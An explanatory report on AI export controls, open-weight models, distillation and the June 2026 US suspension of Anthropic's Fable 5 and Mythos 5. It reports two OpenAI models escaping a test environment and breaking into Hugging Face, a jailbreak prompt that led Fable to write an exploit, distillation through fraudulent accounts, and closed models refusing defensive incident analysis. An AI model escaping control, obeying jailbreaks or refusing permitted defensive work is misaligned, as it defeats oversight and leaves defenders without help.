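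How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as its size. The table below is based on the ministry's explanation to Xinhua and a report by the business news site Caixin (2026) that future open releases can get an automatic licence.

| How a restricted model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a connection to the developer's servers | No export licence |
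| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |
| As weights that the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers, without publication | Ordinary licence |

A German bank could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a developer would need permission to install a restricted, unpublished model on the bank's own machines. Baidu would need this permission for ERNIE 5.0 because it has not published the model's weights. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are larger than the draft allows, but anyone can go on using them because they are already public.

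The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. Companies must state the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October.

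The first registrations were quick. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, adds that both had since released models openly and licensed them abroad. But an official outlet has a reason to publicise easy cases, and the treatment of two well-known companies is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat an obscure one. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mostly want clearer instructions.

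Comments closed on 15 November, and the list was still a draft in early December, so the registration duty continues. No one can yet tell how strictly officials will apply the licences.

The automatic licence makes the October draft generous in some ways. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring public release. The draft did not go that far, but it would still require a developer to ask before publishing a restricted model. The ministry could approve every request this year and start refusing some next year without building a new system.

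China also has a commercial reason to keep approving open-weight releases. Its developers don't have enough chips to serve customers worldwide. When they publish weights, foreigners can run Chinese models on their own Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies gain influence without supplying the computing power.

### How far behind open models are

The value of guarding a model depends on how soon people can download one that is as good. Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in months, by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

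In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap between open and closed models. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity that October.

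These figures may be compatible, because a general index combines many skills and a model can catch up in some sooner than in others. Kimi K3 took first place on a popular leaderboard for website design and coding within a day of its release, according to CNAS. It may not be as good at finding weaknesses in a bank's network. The figure of six or seven months is more relevant to a government worried about hacking.

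All such estimates depend on the tests used. A developer can train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it would on unfamiliar work. Companies also keep stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the best models that exist than behind the best on sale. A single new release can also shrink or widen the gap by months.

Downloads show that people want these models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers had recently overtaken American ones, with about 17 percent of downloads against 16 percent. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a single copy on a cloud service may serve a million people.

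### Distillation

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still distil it by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model to produce similar ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but the method also works on a rival's model if that model answers enough questions.

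Anthropic (2026) claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and outsiders can't examine its records. But the claim is plausible because the method it describes is cheap and well known.

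Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of data by the standards of AI training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, or fragments of words, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, about 500 times as many. Distillation could therefore have supplied only a small part of the training text, although that part may have been unusually valuable. It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation, because the same developers also have capable researchers and, together with their competitors, several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

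A provider can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each can ask and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures work less well when the questions are spread across thousands of accounts. They can also inconvenience honest customers, many of whom use a model's answers to train or test their own software.

### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 more than 270 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open models. They argue that open weights let small companies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or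 reverse". But they think prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need models about as good.

The letter also defends distillation as an ordinary research technique and asks governments to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software and would benefit from cheap models that anyone can run. That benefit doesn't explain every signature, because OpenAI and Google also sell closed models.

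Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example of the argument about defence. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face made progress after switching to a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

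The example shows that closed models can fail a defender at a bad moment. But a closed provider could fix that problem by giving approved security teams a less restricted model. Defenders also need time, because an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take months to update its computers. The argument about equal access works poorly for biological weapons, because a doctor's access to a good model doesn't offset a terrorist's. CNAS warns that if officials wrongly judge an open model safe, people anywhere can adapt it for such uses.

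Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called openness a "red herring" in a 2025 interview. He said he judged a rival's model by its quality, and pointed out that someone has to host a large model on expensive machines whether or not its weights are public. This describes the business fairly but is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need to run only one copy.

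People disagree partly because they have different models in mind. For most of today's open models, the benefits described in the letter are real and a ban would do little for safety. The case for restriction is much stronger for a future model that could help an amateur cause mass deaths. Neither the letter nor Brookings explains at what point a developer should refuse to publish a model's weights.

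### What a ban would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. If the United States banned Kimi K3, it could order Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, to remove the weights, and forbid American cloud companies to run the model. Most businesses would obey, but Chinese websites would still offer the weights, and people could share them through BitTorrent, so an American hacker could have a copy within a day.

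The government would also have to decide what counts as the banned model. Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed from the Chinese original to make it run faster. A company could go further and train the model on its own data until it behaved quite differently. Companies could avoid a ban on the original file alone by making small changes to it, but to enforce a ban on every model derived from it, officials would need a way to recognise those models.

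Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models for a different reason. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful for commerce, but model weights, unlike cars, can be copied for free. A ban might well push American companies towards American suppliers, but it wouldn't keep the weights from anyone determined to have them.

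*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is about 760 H100s. Since Kimi K3 fits on 20 H200s, which have about the same processing speed as H100s, a customer could run more than 35 copies without reaching the threshold. The rule can limit a company that wants to serve millions of people or train a successor, but not a criminal group running one copy.

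### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment. The encryption cases left this unsettled, because the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour. In 2000 another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

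Weights are a harder case than source code because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while a training run produces weights that no one can read in the ordinary sense. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, which resembles publishing a scientific result. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that weights have some protection and still uphold a narrow rule against a model with proven dangers.

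A ban on foreign weights would raise the same problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the requirement burdened their right to receive it. Someone who wanted to download a Chinese model could make a similar argument, although propaganda is much more clearly speech than model weights are.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. Courts have generally wanted licences to publish to come with a quick decision, prompt review by a judge and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The panel in Bernstein's case objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked such safeguards. These safeguards would make a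 licensing system slower to run but much harder to overturn. China's ministries face no comparable obstacle, which is one reason they could introduce a registration duty on the day they announced it.

### Control through a few developers

Neither government can recall published weights, so each has most of its power before release. At that stage each has to deal with only a few companies, because few can afford to train a leading model. Nobody could train Kimi K3 at home, the way Zimmermann wrote PGP.

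China has already shown how much pressure it can put on a company that tries to leave. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that the deal was off. Under the new duty to register a change to foreign control, the ministry would learn of a similar sale before it happened.

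But controlling one country's developers doesn't remove the substitutes. If China stopped all open releases tomorrow, people would keep the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they already had. By Raschka's figures, American open models would match K3.1 Pro in about three months. After that, the best new open model would be about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. This assumes American developers would keep up their pace, but some might publish less if they no longer had to compete with free Chinese models.

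A delay of a few months is useful for giving software companies time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use an equally capable model. It is much less useful for keeping a capability away from everyone permanently, because the United States, China and every other country able to train such a model would have to restrain its own developers.

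## Evidence from bans, shut-offs and approval of hosted models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model from everyone in an evening, which is impossible once the weights are public. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

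### The June 2026 order and its reversal

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

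Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately and skips the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

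A second letter on 26 June let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter listed these partners in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, but access to Mythos was still limited to approved organisations.

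### Why the government acted

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger product (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

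Anthropic denied refusing. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Concern about Chinese access may have been a second motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Anthropic's spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the Fable problem.

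The main technical dispute was over what the Amazon researchers had unlocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a prompt that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot. If that is right, the order withdrew Fable for something people could do with competing models.

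Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute that was costing it money. But the government offered little evidence on the other side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He referred to the department's AI testing centre, but S&P Global (2026) reports no further detail about what that evaluation found. Anthropic says the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

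The government could still have been right to act. On a Friday afternoon, officials had a report from a credible company that a model hundreds of millions of people could use might help attackers, and they could not know how narrow the problem was. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, defends the order on these grounds, saying that the government stops access first and settles the technical argument later. This reasonably justifies a pause of a few days. It is harder to justify eighteen days this way, or to explain why officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

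Some people suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. No public evidence settles the question, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence.

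### Location and nationality

In 2000, three experts estimated that Yahoo could recognise 70 percent of French users from their IP addresses. Anthropic had much better location data in 2026, but an IP address does not show citizenship. Two Canadian engineers in the same Seattle office may share an internet connection, an employer and a job title. If one is a permanent resident of the United States and the other has a temporary work visa, export law counts only the visa holder as a foreign person. Only their documents would show which of them could lawfully use Fable.

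Business customers make this harder because they often connect a model to their own software. When an employee types a question into a company tool, the tool sends it to Anthropic under the company's account, so Anthropic may never learn who asked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace these indirect connections and identify which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models through them.

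A provider could collect identity documents, as banks do. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from some business customers before they could use certain models. But one employee's passport doesn't reveal the nationality of the account's other users, and no company could check millions of people between 5:21 and midnight. The French experts had suggested letting the remaining users declare their nationality on their honour. The French court could accept some false answers because it wanted only to make Nazi auctions hard to reach. The June letter contained no such allowance, and a company that guesses wrong about an export risks heavy penalties.

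Anthropic therefore did what CompuServe had done in 1995 and blocked everyone. The partial restoration on 26 June worked because the government approved a list of organisations and let their foreign staff in, so Anthropic could check organisations instead of individual users. This is practical for a few hundred power companies and banks, but it would be a very slow way to readmit the general public.

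### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis depended on a question that courts have not answered. American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled manufacturing data to a Chinese engineer, it has exported the data to China, even if the engineer never leaves Texas. This is called a deemed export, and it requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

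Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a conversation with a chatbot fits this definition badly. The user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau's long-standing advice on remote computing supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

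The government's best reply is that access may eventually give away what the export rules protect, if a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough for export rules to apply before. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from that program.

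Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers might count as technology under export law, which defines the term as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the provider would then be exporting technology each time it sent them abroad. But this theory would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all use, and the letter named the models without identifying any dangerous category of output.

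Another difficulty was that one of the legal provisions behind the order concerned military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, while the order applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly interest foreign spies, but says using the provision to impose a worldwide requirement is unprecedented.

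The government has a stronger claim to authority over Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Its authority over ordinary customers looks doubtful. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because it used Fable and had employees in Canada. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the government had that authority. Daniel Bernstein's encryption lawsuit had ended in much the same way.

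In November, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres by requiring a licence for the sale of the chips, which is plainly an export. This left the legal status of remote use unsettled, and a future order against a model's users may have to address it directly. Even so, an order with doubtful legal authority was enough to get two models switched off for more than two weeks, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would have needed much longer to rule.

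### What users do when a service disappears

Governments had cut off chatbots before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy and negotiated with the authority. It reopened ChatGPT there on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to training on their data, and an age declaration.

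The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden ban as a natural experiment. They compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. In the first two working days, the Italians' output fell by about half compared with the others', then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a user's location also jumped, according to Google searches and traffic data.

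In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 GitHub users, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The halving in the first version is therefore a poor guide to a ban's economic effects. The ban also lasted only four weeks, at a time when few people had built ChatGPT into their work, and Italian programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's own. The finding that people quickly looked for a way around the block is more reliable, since many could get past it with a VPN in a few minutes.

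People also get around longer restrictions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, and China blocks it as well. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy looked for signs of ChatGPT use in papers that scientists in these and other countries had posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. By August 2023, ChatGPT had apparently helped with about 12.6 percent of the papers, and use was 7.7 percent higher in the countries without legal access.

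Higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean that the restriction increased use. Scientists who don't write English every day have more reason to want help with it, and many of them live in China. To allow for this, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in those under restriction. The gap also appeared before Chinese alternatives were widely available. The method detects a writing style and doesn't observe ChatGPT use directly, but the result is hard to reconcile with an effective block. However, scientists have technical skills, foreign colleagues and a strong reason to publish in English, so they probably evaded the restriction more than the general public did.

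### DeepSeek

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of app store charts, Italy's data protection authority asked the company where it kept Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, though the app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. OpenAI had conceded several points to the same regulator two years earlier, but it wanted European customers, while DeepSeek apparently had little to lose in Italy.

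DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator found problems with its handling of data, and returned in April with a revised privacy policy. People who had already installed the app could keep using it in the meantime, and the website stayed open. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June to consider removing the app after failing to get DeepSeek to change its practices.

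Other governments banned DeepSeek only from official devices. Australia and Taiwan did so in early February, as did several American states. Such a ban is much easier to enforce because a ministry controls its own computers. It also addresses a smaller problem, the risk that officials will send sensitive information to China, so private use of the chatbot hardly matters.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app because of concerns about data security and propaganda. Offering the model while banning the app makes sense if the main concern is who receives the data. Open weights help a regulator with that concern, because people can use the model without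 sending anything to China. They defeat a ban only if its purpose is to stop people from using the model itself.

### Limits that providers set themselves

Many restrictions on hosted models come from the provider. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, and in June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would do more to block their software from its models. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered free or discounted service to developers about to lose access. The block probably inconvenienced many people, but it also gave OpenAI's competitors new customers.

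If access depends only on location, a Chinese company can use a subsidiary elsewhere to get around a ban. To close this gap, in September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China from using its services. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lost access even if all its employees were Singaporean. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The US government later used a similar ownership test in its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

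Ownership is easier to check than nationality for a large company with published financial accounts, but much harder for a small one with a nominee director. An ownership rule also does nothing to stop someone who lies. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese developers used to distil Claude also got around its country limits. Anthropic's rules can keep out an ordinary business that wants a contract and an invoice, but they are weaker against a competitor willing to open thousands of accounts under false names.

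### Approval in China, Europe and the United States

Governments can also require approval before a model reaches the public, as China has since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit prevents developers from passing by making the model refuse to discuss politics.

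By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Research and internal business tools don't need registration, so the system controls what the public can use more than what companies can build. Foreign chatbots have mostly stayed out of China. Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones, for example, used Google's Gemini in most of the world but Baidu's model in China. App stores help enforce the rule. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rule took effect. The regulator can also have a foreign service blocked if it ignores the requirement.

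The European Union's AI Act puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but it does not require approval before release. Providers must document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report major incidents. Most foreign providers also need a representative in the EU. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

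This gives the EU strong leverage over OpenAI and Google, which earn a lot of money in Europe. A developer with no European business could respond as DeepSeek did to Italy. The EU also can't force a foreign provider to serve Europeans. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July because of regulators' privacy concerns. During the June 2026 shutdown, European customers lost access to Fable because of an American order, and European law gave them no way to get it back.

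The American system dates from 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order calls this framework voluntary and says the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

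Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. It also notes that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves. A covered model might therefore never reach the public.

| | China | European Union | United States |
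|---|---|---|---|
| When the state acts | Before a service opens to the public | Mostly after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What it examines | Mainly the content of answers and training data | Documentation, copyright policy and, for the largest models, serious risks | Hacking abilities |
| Are the criteria public? | Largely | Yes | No |
| What can happen to a provider that ignores the system | Closure or blocking | A fine or removal from the market | No penalty in the order, but possible export controls |

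### Whether the American review is voluntary

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. According to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, the company added that it did not want government vetting of access to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

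The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That paper accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that an administration could use secret criteria to favour friendly companies or demand changes to a model's output. In its hypothetical example, the Republican Party gets early access to a model before an election and the Democrats get none.

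A White House official said that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. But two weeks earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler also weakened the denial in Congress. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the June order, and that companies now know this.

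The government has a case for working informally. A model's abilities can change faster than an agency can write a rule, and developers would learn from a published hacking test what to train for, while attackers might learn what to try. Kessler also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". An informal system can be less burdensome than a formal one, since both companies released their models to the public within a few weeks. China's registration process doesn't offer that flexibility to a service that has not yet passed.

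But a developer that could lose its product in an evening isn't really free to decline. The critics' description seems broadly right for the largest American companies, although it rests on only two cases, and OpenAI may have agreed partly for its own reasons. The arrangement also lacks most of the features that make a licence tolerable to companies, such as known criteria, a deadline and an appeal. The June letter did not go through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary export licence application gets.

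Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

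### What hosted models share with internet platforms

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument is more convincing for weights that people can copy than for hosted models, since the order to Anthropic took effect worldwide by midnight. Anthropic's control of its servers gave the government a chokepoint, much as Yahoo's control of its auction pages had meant that it could remove them.

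Users may give up a model more easily than a social network. People who leave TikTok lose followers they gained over years, which is partly why the American government hesitated to remove it. If Fable is shut off, its users can put the same questions to another chatbot a minute later. A government therefore risks less public anger by shutting off a model, but it also achieves less unless the alternatives are noticeably worse or face the same restriction.

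A provider also processes every request, so a government can ask for something more precise than a ban. While Fable was offline, Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming questions than before. Anthropic developed this safeguard to satisfy Washington, yet after June it applied to users everywhere. By contrast, the EU's highest court had let Google apply European privacy law mainly to searches from Europe.

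Open-weight models limit this power most where they are already good enough. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit as Fable, withdrawing Fable did not keep that skill from anyone willing to download a Chinese model. But open models were still some months behind Mythos's best hacking abilities, so restricting the strongest hosted model could have kept its most advanced skills scarce for about that long. Hospitals and power companies could benefit from the delay if the government's list of trusted partners included them.

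## The record of international institutions for the internet

When Washington cut off Fable in June 2026, European governments had no international body that could review the decision. The internet has had international institutions since the 1990s, and their record gives some idea of what states will agree on once they can enforce their own laws at home. States have kept one system of names and addresses, and many cooperate against hackers. They have agreed on very little about what people may say online, how far governments may spy, or where companies may keep data.

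### ICANN and the end of American oversight

The root zone is a small file at the top of the domain name system that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .tr, and the servers that hold its names. Whoever edits this file decides which top-level domains exist for almost all internet users.

ICANN took over this work in 1998, but the US Commerce Department still approved each change. Other governments objected at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. According to CircleID's *Internet Governance*, the United States apparently refused to consider any change to its role. Governments settled for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to officials, companies, engineers and campaigners but has no power to make decisions.

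Milton Mueller told Hendrix that two events changed American minds about overseeing ICANN. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, other governments kept asking why one government oversaw a supposedly private institution. The Snowden disclosures that followed had nothing to do with ICANN, but they made any American privilege harder to defend. In 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its oversight, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place.

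ICANN also had to become more accountable. Under its new bylaws, bodies that represent its constituencies can jointly reject its budget or remove its directors. Senator Ted Cruz argued that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China and that censorship would follow, but the contract still ended on 1 October 2016.

Russia and China have censored heavily since then, but with their own filters, which don't require ICANN's help. Ukraine made the best-known attempt to use the root against a country when it asked ICANN to remove .ru after the Russian invasion in 2022, and ICANN refused. ICANN's independence from the US government is less certain, because it is still a California corporation subject to American law and has never had to resist a direct order to cut off a country.

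### The Dubai conference

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, called the Dubai conference to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Delegates considerably weakened the most disputed proposals. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries* quotes the final text, under which governments "should endeavour" to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" (spam). Another clause excludes the content of communications from the treaty.

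Delegates also voted to recognise a right of states to use international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions had an interest in such a right. Opponents had argued that human rights belong to individuals, not to states.

The United States then refused to sign. According to Khalil (2012), 89 countries signed and 55 did not. EDRi's *WCIT* (2012) reports that the 55 included Canada, Australia, Britain and several other EU members. The ITU's head pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people.

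The wording was mild, but the United States and the other dissenters refused it because they objected to having anything about the internet in the treaty, according to CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012). They also reasonably worried about spam filtering, since a filter has to examine messages to recognise spam, and a government could use the same equipment to look for other things.

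The conference left two sets of rules, one from 1988 and one from 2012. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* predicted that this would have little immediate effect. Internet traffic did not depend on either text because it mostly moves under private contracts between networks. If Mueller is right, the main result was ICANN's independence from the US government, which few of the signatories had planned.

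### Two cybercrime treaties

A thief in one country can empty a bank account in another while the evidence is on a server in a third. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001 to deal with such cases. Countries that join must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse images, give police powers to preserve electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night for urgent foreign requests. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation.

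The drafters put the ban on racist speech in a separate protocol instead of the main treaty, largely because the First Amendment would have kept the United States from banning such speech. Another protocol, from 2022, would let police ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details.

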